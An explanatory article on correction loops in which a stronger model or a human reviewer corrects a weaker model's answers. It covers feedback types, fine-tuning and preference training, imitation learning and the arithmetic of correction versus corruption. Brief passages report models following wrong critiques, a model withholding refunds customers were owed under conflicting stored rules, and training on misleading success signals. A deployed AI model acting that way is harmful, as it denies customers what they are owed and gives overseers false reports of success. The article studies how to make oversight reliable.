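# Correcting a weaker model's answers with a stronger model or a human: how reliable is the feedback loop?

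## What is a correction loop, and what would make one reliable?

In a correction loop, a person or a second AI system checks an AI system's answers, and the corrections are used to fix those answers or to change the system that gave them. Most such loops today involve language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. Large models tend to be more accurate than small ones but cost more to run, so a company may give the daily work to a small model and reserve a more expensive checker, either a large model or an employee, for reviewing its answers.

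Suppose an online shop uses a small model to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. Every evening, a larger model or a reviewer on the support team reads some of the day's answers and rewrites the bad ones. At the end of the week, the shop's engineers use the rewrites to update the small model, either by training it further on them or by adding them to the documents it draws on. The updated model then answers the next week's questions. In this loop, the small model is the corrected model, and the larger model or human reviewer is the corrector.

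Airbnb has run a similar loop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report a pilot in which 40 support agents handled more than 5,000 customer cases with a model suggesting replies. The agents picked the better of two suggestions, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which background documents were relevant, and flagged knowledge the system lacked. Retraining on these notes took weeks, compared with three months under the old process. The score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Training on notes from the old process raised it to 0.868, so a good part of the gain did not depend on the new loop. Airbnb also checked the agents' feedback with an automatic filter, which removed 34.5% of the examples before the reply-writing model learned from them.

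### What the corrector hands over

A corrector can give the system a verdict, a critique, a replacement answer or a reaction, and each leaves the system a different amount of work to do. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) divides human feedback in a roughly similar way, into evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit feedback.

A verdict is just "right" or "wrong". In one example from *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models with written feedback, the model learns only that its solution is incorrect. It then has to work out where the mistake is and how to fix it, which models can sometimes do. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On programming tasks, Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did 17 to 26 percentage points better with a bare notice of failure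 than in five independent attempts, because it could work out why the code had failed. But on tasks that require specialist knowledge and have a list of requirements to meet, models repaired 34.4% of the requirements they had first missed after a bare verdict, compared with 36.5% when they started afresh with no feedback.

A critique identifies what is wrong and leaves the system to fix it. On the same specialist tasks, the repair rate was 36.8% when the critic had not seen the list of requirements, about the same as with no feedback, and 73.8% when it had. Even fluent critiques helped very little without that information. The system also has to decide whether to believe the critique, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including the incorrect ones.

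A corrector that supplies a replacement answer also fixes the mistake. The system must still work out why the new answer is better and which other questions the same lesson covers, and sometimes it can't. Suppose the reviewer at the shop looks up a payment record that the small model cannot open, then writes "your refund left on Tuesday". The sentence is true, but a model trained to imitate it learns to make up dates. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the logs of a real support desk. They broke 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and found that the documents and customer records available to the model fully supported only 74.8% of them.

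Reactions are the most ambiguous kind of correction, because the system must first infer whether there was an error at all. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, or that it was true but unwelcome. Some reactions are more informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts users' negative replies into rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. An explained fix is effectively a critique from a user. But no reaction can convey knowledge the user did not have. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, let a small model learn from simulated customers who could not see whether it had actually changed their booking or order. Of the conversations counted as successes because the customer thanked the model, 80% had failed.

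Working systems often combine these forms. In *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), one component splits a long answer into single claims, looks up evidence for each one and labels it with a verdict of true, false or unverified. The false and unverified claims, along with the evidence against the false ones, form a critique, which a second model uses to rewrite the answer, producing a replacement. In the paper's worked example, the method's estimate of the share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93, but one false claim remains.

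### Why a second look should help, and when it doesn't

One argument for correction loops is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but checking a full grid takes almost none. The alignment researcher Jan Leike writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily decide whether a suspected bug is real once someone points it out.

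Language models show this asymmetry too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, one step at a time. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. A checker that approved every step would score the same as the share of right steps, so only the margin above that share reflects skill at checking. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a similar pattern with plain facts. It trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it when asked.

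Still, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei's own counterexample is an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write. In an extreme case from computer science, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Tasks with many acceptable answers can also be harder to check than to do, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, because the producer needs only one good answer while the checker must be able to tell any good answer from a bad one. Where no exact check exists, as in creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that a judge gives only an approximate opinion of quality. Picking answers by that opinion improves them on average but doesn't guarantee the quality of any single answer.

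Some parts of a support reply are easier to check than others. Anyone with the payment record can confirm the refund amount in seconds, but it takes judgment to tell whether the reply addresses what upset the customer. Wei's most practical point is that preparation can make some hard checks easier. An answer key or a good set of software tests takes effort to create once, then makes every later check easy.

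The other reason to expect correction to work is that the corrector knows more than the corrected model, or can see something it can't. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as checkers and found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking answers to them, and that strong models' errors are harder to detect than weak models' errors. Both results favour using a strong model to check a weak one, but they also suggest that the advantage shrinks as the weak model improves, because its remaining mistakes will be less obvious.

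The advantage disappears if the corrector has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it corrects, for instance because both rely on the same outdated help page. Giving the corrector the new facts may not be enough. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct when asked to check it. A corrector like this would state this year's refund rule if asked, but would also approve a reply that quoted last year's.

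A human corrector is not always more capable than the model being corrected. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) studied how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at the skills a task requires. Such systems were mostly hypothetical then. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. People could accept the result without being better mathematicians than Claude, because a proof-checking program can confirm each step. Refund disputes have no equivalent check. A person may still be the better corrector there, but perhaps mainly because they can look up the payment record or phone the customer, rather than because of better judgment.

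### Three things "reliable" can mean

Calling a correction loop reliable may mean that it finds the errors, that its corrections are right, or that the system improves after learning from them.

Whether it finds the errors is a matter of counting, and the count requires ground truth: the right answer as fixed by something independent of both the model and the corrector, such as a test, a record or an expert panel. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) supplies a real count. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered legal questions about statutes, and a model acting as judge marked each answer correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers then rated the answers themselves, with the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Rounded to whole numbers, 100 answers came out like this:

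| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 61 | 1 (escaped error) | 62 |
| Judge flags it | 11 (false alarms) | 27 (caught errors) | 38 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the corrector flags, here 27 of 28, or 96%. An escaped error is a wrong answer that passes the check and goes into use. A false alarm is a right answer that the corrector flags as wrong, and this judge raised 11, or 15% of the right answers. The judge and humans agreed on 88% of the answers overall, but that figure doesn't show that most disagreements were false alarms. The judge was strict and tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail. A lenient judge could reach the same 88% while letting 11 errors through, which would be much worse for a shop giving refund advice.

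A company running such a loop day to day sees only the totals, 62 passed and 38 flagged. It can't tell a caught error from a false alarm without getting ground truth for at least a sample. That ground truth usually comes from people, who also make mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave human evaluators the consistency tests it had designed for models and found their judgments fragile too, with marked inconsistency on complex tasks.

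Someone still has to write a better answer for each of the 27 errors caught, and each of the 11 false alarms may lead them to spoil a good answer. The correction rate and the corruption rate measure these two effects, and the balance between them determines whether a corrector helps. Yen and colleagues found such spoiling when they examined 842 revisions. They classed 44% as addressing all the feedback, but many of those still failed because the model, in fixing one thing, had broken a requirement that its earlier attempt met. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test directly for this kind of damage with 100 claims taken to be true, each paired with conflicting evidence, where the proper correction is to change nothing.

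The last step, learning, can go badly even when every judgment before it was correct. Kongsilp also ran the customer-service experiment with a perfect judge, the benchmark's own check of whether the job had been done. It caught every error and raised no false alarms, so each night the small model trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. After 30 days, the model's score across all the test tasks had fallen from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the successful conversations concerned airline bookings, and the model improved slightly on those tasks, from 28% to 35%. Its score on telephone support, which it never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%. The size of the overall fall is uncertain because there were only three runs, the tests were small, and Kongsilp had no untrained model alongside for comparison.

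Stoianov and colleagues found a different trade-off in a larger model. They had the human operators' replies rewritten to keep only claims supported by the available evidence, then trained the model on the rewritten replies. The share of the model's text answers flagged for unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules fell from 68.6% to 23.7%, but the share of its responses that addressed what the customer needed also fell, from 89.0% to 55.2%. They suggest that the deleted claims may have contained the information that would have resolved the request.

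## How does a correction change the system that made the mistake?

The shop's engineers can use a reviewer's correction without retraining the small model, either by passing it to the model while it is still working on the customer's request or by writing it down where the model will read it next time. They can also train the model on the correction, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Advice given during a task is gone once the task ends, and anyone can delete a written rule. A change to the weights can affect every later answer, including ones nobody meant to change, and the practical way to undo it is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

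### Advice during the task

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool the company released in April 2026 that lets a cheap model consult a more capable one partway through a task. The cheap model, or executor, does all the work: it searches, edits files and writes the answer. It can call the advisor at any point. The call contains no text, but Anthropic's servers forward the whole conversation so far, including search results and whatever the executor has just written. The executor can include a specific question by writing it just before the call. The advisor, which has no tools, replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the executor carries on.

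The gains at launch varied a lot between pairs of models. With advice from Opus 4.6, the mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. The Haiku comparison is cleaner because Sonnet's setup changed in other ways when the advisor was added. Its extended reasoning was switched off and it was given special instructions, so the 2.7 points don't isolate the effect of the advice.

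Anthropic has since published figures for newer models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 with advice from Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, at 63% of the cost. Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, says the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

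The weak point is that the executor decides when to call the advisor. If the shop's model confidently misreads the refund rule, it has no reason to make a call. A call about something else might expose the mistake, since the advisor reads the whole conversation, but this isn't reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that executors tend to call too rarely in some kinds of work, particularly coding, and has tried adding reminders. A reminder after the first turn raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, but had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. Reminders can also come too early. On tasks where the executor would normally make its first call at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor may have had too little to look at.

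A stricter instruction requires Haiku, the executor, to consult the advisor before it first changes any file, even if the change is a single line. In Anthropic's tests, a close variant of this instruction raised Haiku's pass rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points. Because the consultation is mandatory, it can catch errors that wouldn't have prompted Haiku to seek help. A consultation before the work starts can't catch mistakes made later, so the same instructions also call for another one when Haiku judges the task complete.

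None of this advice carries over to the next task, which the executor starts with the same tendencies as before. Developers could save and reuse advice from some advisors, but when the newest Opus model gives the advice, Anthropic encrypts it so that the executor can read it but the developer can't.

### Corrections stored as text

Writing a correction down makes it last. The simplest place to do this is the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. A memory works similarly, but the system stores many separate notes and looks up the ones that seem relevant.

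Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, gives an example from a customer-support benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was looking for a cheaper setup and switched to Sonnet 5, which scored 88.9% on the tickets used for tuning. Claude Code then read the tickets Sonnet had got wrong and added rules to the prompt about where to send requests and how to apply a cap on refunds. Accuracy rose to 98.9% at the same cost. On 14 tickets not used in the search, the new setup scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original. The gap is fewer than two tickets, and the original setup used a different model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the rules.

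Stored corrections can also stop being useful. Martin tested what happens when a company upgrades its model but keeps a prompt full of old corrections. In one version, two refund rules contradicted each other, and Opus 5.5 held back four refunds that customers were owed while it asked them to confirm.

A larger example comes from a Chinese parcel carrier, where auditors decide whether to accept appeals about liability for damaged goods. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, recorded how two expert auditors worked and had a language model draft decision rules from the recordings. They then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round, they applied the rules to cases the auditors had already decided and checked whether each disagreement came from a missing rule, a wrong rule, or two conflicting rules. They grouped errors with the same cause, wrote one fix per group, and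 checked that it didn't cause errors in cases the rules had previously got right.

Some causes would have been hard to guess. For example, the rules treated the liability code in the carrier's software as the original, but the software shows the current code, which the reviewer may have changed minutes earlier. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in one round before the researchers noticed. They changed the rules to use what the reviewer had written instead.

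The deployed system doesn't use a language model at all. A person turned the rules into 1,193 lines of ordinary program code and kept extending them for 22 days. On the main benchmark the program was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the language model it replaced. That sounds like a clear success, but the auditors approve about three quarters of appeals, so a system that approved everything would also do well:

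| Share of decisions that match the auditors' | Cases used to develop the rules (993) | Held-out cases (1,462) | Cases from a recent week (894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Refined rules, run as a program | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Same program, with Opus 4.6 deciding unresolved cases | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

On the held-out cases, the program scores 0.7 points higher than approving every appeal, a difference well within the margin of error. It is still more useful, because it finds some of the appeals that should be rejected. Sending the unresolved cases to a language model made the results worse, because the model rejected too many of them.

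The auditors' decisions are also imperfect as ground truth. The auditors saw the system's answer before giving their own, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may have biased them towards agreeing with it. If so, the accuracy figures are too high, and the next round of corrections contains some of the system's errors.

Written rules can also make a strong model less accurate. On a separate set of 139 cases, Opus 4.6 was right 82.7% of the time with no rules, 74.1% with the first draft and 77.2% with the rules after eight rounds of refinement. The researchers think that strong models defer to explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. Kimi, a weaker model, gained 22.8 points from the same first draft. On the main benchmark, however, Opus scored 69.8% with the refined rules and 43.8% without them, so whether a strong model benefits seems to depend heavily on the cases.

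### Training on corrected answers

The most direct way to put a correction into the weights is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. The engineers pair each customer's question with the reviewer's rewritten reply and train the model to produce that reply. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training penalises the model for every token of the corrected reply that it considered unlikely:

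loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the corrected reply, and p is the probability the model gave that token after reading everything before it. A token the model gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

The wrong answer doesn't appear in this formula. If the reviewer changed one date in a 60-word reply, the model trains on all 60 words, and nothing marks the date as the correction.

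Preference training does use the wrong answer. The original reply and its correction form a natural pair, with the correction as the preferred one. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues gave a widely used formula for such pairs:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻) ) ] )

The corrected reply is y⁺ and the original is y⁻. The model assigns each reply a probability p, which was p₀ before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the gap between the two replies. The loss falls as the correction gains probability relative to the original. Words that the two replies share at the start cancel out, so the training signal comes from where they differ.

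That makes the pair more informative, but it also makes training more sensitive to whatever else the reviewer changed. If reviewers usually make replies longer while fixing them, the model may learn that longer is better. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, it can fall even while the corrected reply becomes less likely, as long as the original's likelihood falls faster.

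### Correcting the model where it actually goes wrong

Both kinds of training depend on which situations the examples cover. A model trained only on good replies has not been trained to continue sensibly after a bad start. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell studied this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), for programs that learn by imitating an expert.

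Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a person driving, and it makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the person encountered. One mistake may put the car at the edge of the road, where the person never drove. The recordings don't show how to get back, so the program may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes in a drive of T steps grows in proportion to εT².

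The remedy, called DAgger, is to let the program drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. The program then trains again with the expert's answers added to its training data, and the cycle repeats. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to εT, where ε is now the program's error rate in those situations and T is the number of steps.

With an error rate of 1%, a program whose first mistake spoils every later step will average about 11 bad steps on a 50-step drive, compared with half a bad step if it recovers from each mistake at once. On a 100-step drive, the averages are about 37 and 1. This improvement requires that mistakes be repairable. If the shop's model has sent money to the wrong account, knowing what to do next may not help much, and the harm from one early mistake can again grow with the length of the task.

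A language model's answer is a sequence of steps too, because each token it writes becomes part of what it reads before choosing the next one. On-policy distillation applies the DAgger idea to these steps. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer of its own, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token of it. The student trains to reduce this quantity, averaged over its own answers:

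loss = Σₜ [ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Each token adds ln(p/q) to the loss, where p is the probability the student gave the token and q is the probability the teacher would have given it. Suppose the student writes "your refund left on Tuesday" after giving "Tuesday" a 50% chance, and the teacher would have given it 5%. That token adds 2.3 to the loss, and training makes it less likely in that position. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the token adds −0.5, and training makes it more likely.

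Training the student to copy the teacher's answers uses the fine-tuning formula from earlier, with the teacher's text as the corrected reply. The student then learns to continue openings written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, it learns to continue its own openings, including the bad ones, and the teacher scores each token instead of giving the whole answer a single score. This requires a teacher that can supply probabilities for text it didn't write, which rules out human reviewers and commercial models whose probabilities are private. The teacher's scores may also be poor guidance when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would produce.

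### From a logged failure to a new version

Xiaomi's SeerRay Team has built a loop on similar reasoning for an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, 2026). The loop starts with failed runs from production logs and internal tests, with names and other private details removed. An annotator replays each run, finds the first important error, and records the right action and a short reason. The annotator ignores later errors because most of them follow from the first. For example, once the agent has opened the wrong page, nearly everything it does there will be wrong.

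The corrected action becomes a training example for that step. The team also keeps the wrong action in the history so that the agent can practise recovering from it. Human annotators can't correct every run, so a stronger model monitors other runs and scores each step. After several low scores in a row, it takes over for a limited number of steps, brings the agent back to a workable path and returns control. Most of the situations in the data therefore result from the agent's own actions, as in DAgger. Unlike DAgger's expert, the stronger model demonstrates a way back only after detecting a problem.

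The finished agent completed 72.0% of 100 tasks on real phones. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because the main experiments compare the agent with other companies' models and not with a version trained without the corrections. The agent scored lowest, at 43.8%, on tasks about refusing risky actions and noticing impossible requests. Every other model in that comparison also did poorly on those tasks.

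A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer reveals much less about what went wrong than a phone agent's failed run, in which a patient annotator can find the error. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about internal matters such as company policies and benefits. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised sources, other components rephrase it and search for documents, and a language model writes the answer. Any of these can cause a bad answer. For example, when someone asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router chose the source for public holidays instead of the one for company policies.

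In three months, users gave 495 negative ratings. The team traced 26 of them to the router and estimated that about 16 came from bad rephrasing. It classed the other 453, or 91.5%, as "other errors". The team then retrained the router and the rephrasing component, but even a perfect repair of both would have left most of the complaints unresolved.

A language model acting as judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong source, but only 32 of them had been. The other 108 flags, 77% of the total, were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues write that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which seems inconsistent with those counts. If the team had trained the router on all 140 flags without checking them, it would have taught it more wrong answers than right ones.

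The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to replace the 70-billion-parameter router. The smaller model matched the old router's 96% accuracy and cut the time per question from 0.26 seconds to 0.08. The team also found 10 rephrasing errors among 250 negative ratings, chose four, and had a larger model generate 5,000 artificial examples from them. The new rephraser scored 77.5% on test questions from the same artificial set, compared with 73.8% for the old one. This test measures performance on variations of four known mistakes, so it can't show whether employees got better answers.

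In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) give most of this process to an AI agent, which sorts the failures, writes training examples, retrains the model and decides whether to keep the result. They tested it on a small model that classifies requests into 30 categories, such as "translate" or "change language". The requests came from a public benchmark, so the right answers were known. The model classified 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly, and the agent worked on the other 453.

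The agent first looked for patterns in the errors. Many questions that began with "how long", for instance, were misclassified as asking the time. It then assembled 1,254 training examples, including corrected failures and pairs of similar requests that belong in different categories. In general it retrains from the original base model, not the latest version, so that restoring an older set of examples also restores the older behaviour.

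The retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right, or 99.3%. The corrections used to retrain it came from these same failures, so the result shows that the model learned them but is little evidence of how it would handle new requests. The agent also tested the new model on 198 requests that the old one had got right, and it got 197 of them right. At that rate, about 13 of the 2,546 earlier successes would have turned into errors, far fewer than the 450 failures it fixed.

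One of the three remaining failures was a labelling mistake in the benchmark. The agent added 17 examples aimed at the other two and retrained, but accuracy fell to 98.5%, so it went back to the previous version. The drop amounts to about four answers on the failure set in a single training run, so it could as easily be due to chance as to interference from the new examples. Going back was reasonable either way, because the extra training had shown no benefit.

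Retraining did far more damage in simulations where some of the logged questions were corrupted. Atreja and colleagues assumed that about 30% of the failures on noisy questions got no review, so that the model trained on its own wrong answers, and that about half of the badly corrupted questions got a wrong correction. Retraining a model for school mathematics problems on all the data lowered its accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch, in which 15% of the questions were corrupted. When the agent filtered the data and rejected versions of the model that did worse, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2% over three batches.

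Better corrections alone didn't close the gap. In a separate test on the same kind of problems, every question came with a correct answer, even the 40% that were corrupted. A model trained on all the questions scored 64.4%, while one trained only on the clean questions scored 71.2%.

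## When does adding a corrector raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Suppose the shop's small model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a larger model revises every answer before the customer sees it. The revision will fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between these two numbers, which can be small even when both are large. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates them with a short formula.

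Let p be the share of answers that are right before the step, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the step fixes a fraction c of them, which adds (1 − p)c to accuracy. Right answers make up a share p, and the step spoils a fraction g of them, which subtracts pg. Nothing else affects the score, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg

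This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of answers as long as the same right-or-wrong test applies before and after. Accuracy rises if the first term is larger than the second, which means

c > g × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the larger model fixes half of the wrong answers (c = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the right ones (g = 0.05). If the small model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, the larger model fixes 100 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 40 of the right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If the small model gets 950 right, the same corrector fixes 25 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils about 48 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. It falls because the corrector has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

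The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 95%, a corrector that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. Liu and Meng independently derived the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

### Repeating the step

If one revision raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, a second one looks worth trying. At the same rates it would bring accuracy to 88.7%, and a third to 89.9%. A model that starts at 95% drops to 92.8%, then 91.7%. Both are heading for the point where the step spoils as many answers as it fixes:

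(1 − p)c = pg, so p = c / (c + g)

With c = 0.5 and g = 0.05, that is about 0.91. This is also the break-even point for a single revision, so this corrector raises accuracy if the initial accuracy is below 91% and lowers it if the initial accuracy is higher.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in different notation and showed that each round multiplies the distance between the accuracy and the limit by 1 − c − g. They compared the predicted curves with five rounds of self-correction by eight models. In one test, they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to values from 0% to 100%, and the accuracy always ended up at the same level. A corrector that never spoils a right answer has a limit of 100%, even if it rarely fixes a wrong one.

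All of this assumes that c and g stay the same from round to round, so the 91% is a rough guide at best. Yang and colleagues found the rates nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but they may well change in other loops. A corrector will probably fix the easy errors first, leaving harder ones, which lowers c. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs repeatedly, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. If some programs are easy to repair and others nearly impossible, the first round or two will repair most of the fixable errors. Accuracy could then rise for a while and fall later, which can't happen in this example if the rates are constant.

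### When the helper is the weaker model

Reitich's main experiment used 500 arithmetic problems that a program had generated along with their answers. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, first solved the problems separately. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solutions in view. Neither model was told to look for mistakes in those solutions.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
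|---|---|---|
| Right before | 419 of 500 (83.8%) | 173 of 500 (34.6%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 32 of 81 (c = 0.40) | 263 of 327 (c = 0.80) |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (g = 0.27) | 10 of 173 (g = 0.06) |
| Right after | 337 of 500 (67.4%) | 426 of 500 (85.2%) |

Mistral's solutions fixed 40% of Llama's 81 wrong answers, but they also made 114 right answers wrong. Accuracy would have fallen even if they had fixed all 81.

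When Llama corrects Mistral instead, accuracy rises by about 51 percentage points. But Mistral with Llama's help got 426 problems right, only seven more than the 419 Llama got right alone. Someone who already had Llama's full solutions could have used those and skipped Mistral, with almost the same result. A correction step can pass the break-even test by a wide margin and still add almost nothing to what the corrector would achieve alone. Correction makes more sense when the corrector sees only a fraction of the answers, or when checking takes much less work than answering.

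Reitich also tested how a helper affects answers that are already correct. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 small Python tasks, and 357 passed their tests. Reitich then had Llama revise those 357 programs. When given only the task and its own program, Llama broke 28. When also given an artifact that Mistral, the helper, had produced for the task, it broke 100. The two conditions were otherwise identical. Llama broke 83 programs only with the artifact and 11 only without it.

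The experiment left out the 603 programs that had failed at the start, so it can't show whether the helper's material did more harm than good overall. If revision breaks 100 working programs, it has to repair more than 100 of those 603, or about 17%, to raise accuracy. That may well be possible here, because Llama's first attempts were so poor. If 857 of the 960 programs had passed at first and revision broke the same 28% of them, it would break about 240 programs, more than the 103 left to repair.

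### When a model corrects itself

The limiting case is a model that reviews its own answer without new evidence, such as test results or a payment record.

Huang, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known early result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. Reitich points out that little can be learned from those totals about how often GPT-4 fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. It had only nine wrong answers at first, so it may have fixed anywhere from none to all nine, and spoiled between eight and 17. When Huang and colleagues had it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, the score rose to 195, so it fixed four. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models succeeded at general tasks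 by prompting themselves for feedback, but self-correction did work where reliable feedback came from outside.

Newer models do somewhat better, though not consistently. Liu and Meng found that self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference for o4-mini, and lowered accuracy for GPT-5. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models an answer to a mathematics question and asked which of four explanations lay behind it. After a second look, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are small, but the second look costs money and didn't improve accuracy. Tao and colleagues also tried up to five rounds with two older models, and almost all of the change came in the first.

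Tao and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that sees only its own earlier answer receives no new information about the right one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paid annotators in the same experiment got no new information either, and their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. A second look can help if it involves new work, such as adding up a column of figures again from the bottom, and the models may not have done much new work. The instruction to agree or disagree with an earlier answer may also have mattered. On another task, rating film reviews, all five older models got worse when they revised, but the decline was smaller when they were told to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error.

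In a further test, Tao and colleagues told the five older models whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the right one. With three explanations left after a wrong answer, random guessing would fix 33% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and the Llama and Mistral models fixed only about 17%. Accuracy still rose for all five. Much of the gain for the weaker models came from keeping right answers, which they did at least 97% of the time when told they were right.

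The broadest data come from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who tested 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a text, school mathematics, and puzzles about cause and correlation. Self-revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. It did so in 20 of 28 for the yes-or-no questions, but in only 10 of 28 for mathematics and 9 of 26 for the puzzles. Zhang's counts for individual models also make it possible to work out how many right answers each one could have spoiled before the revision became a net loss:

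| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even share spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | none (gains even if it spoils all) | +25.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, mathematics | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 |

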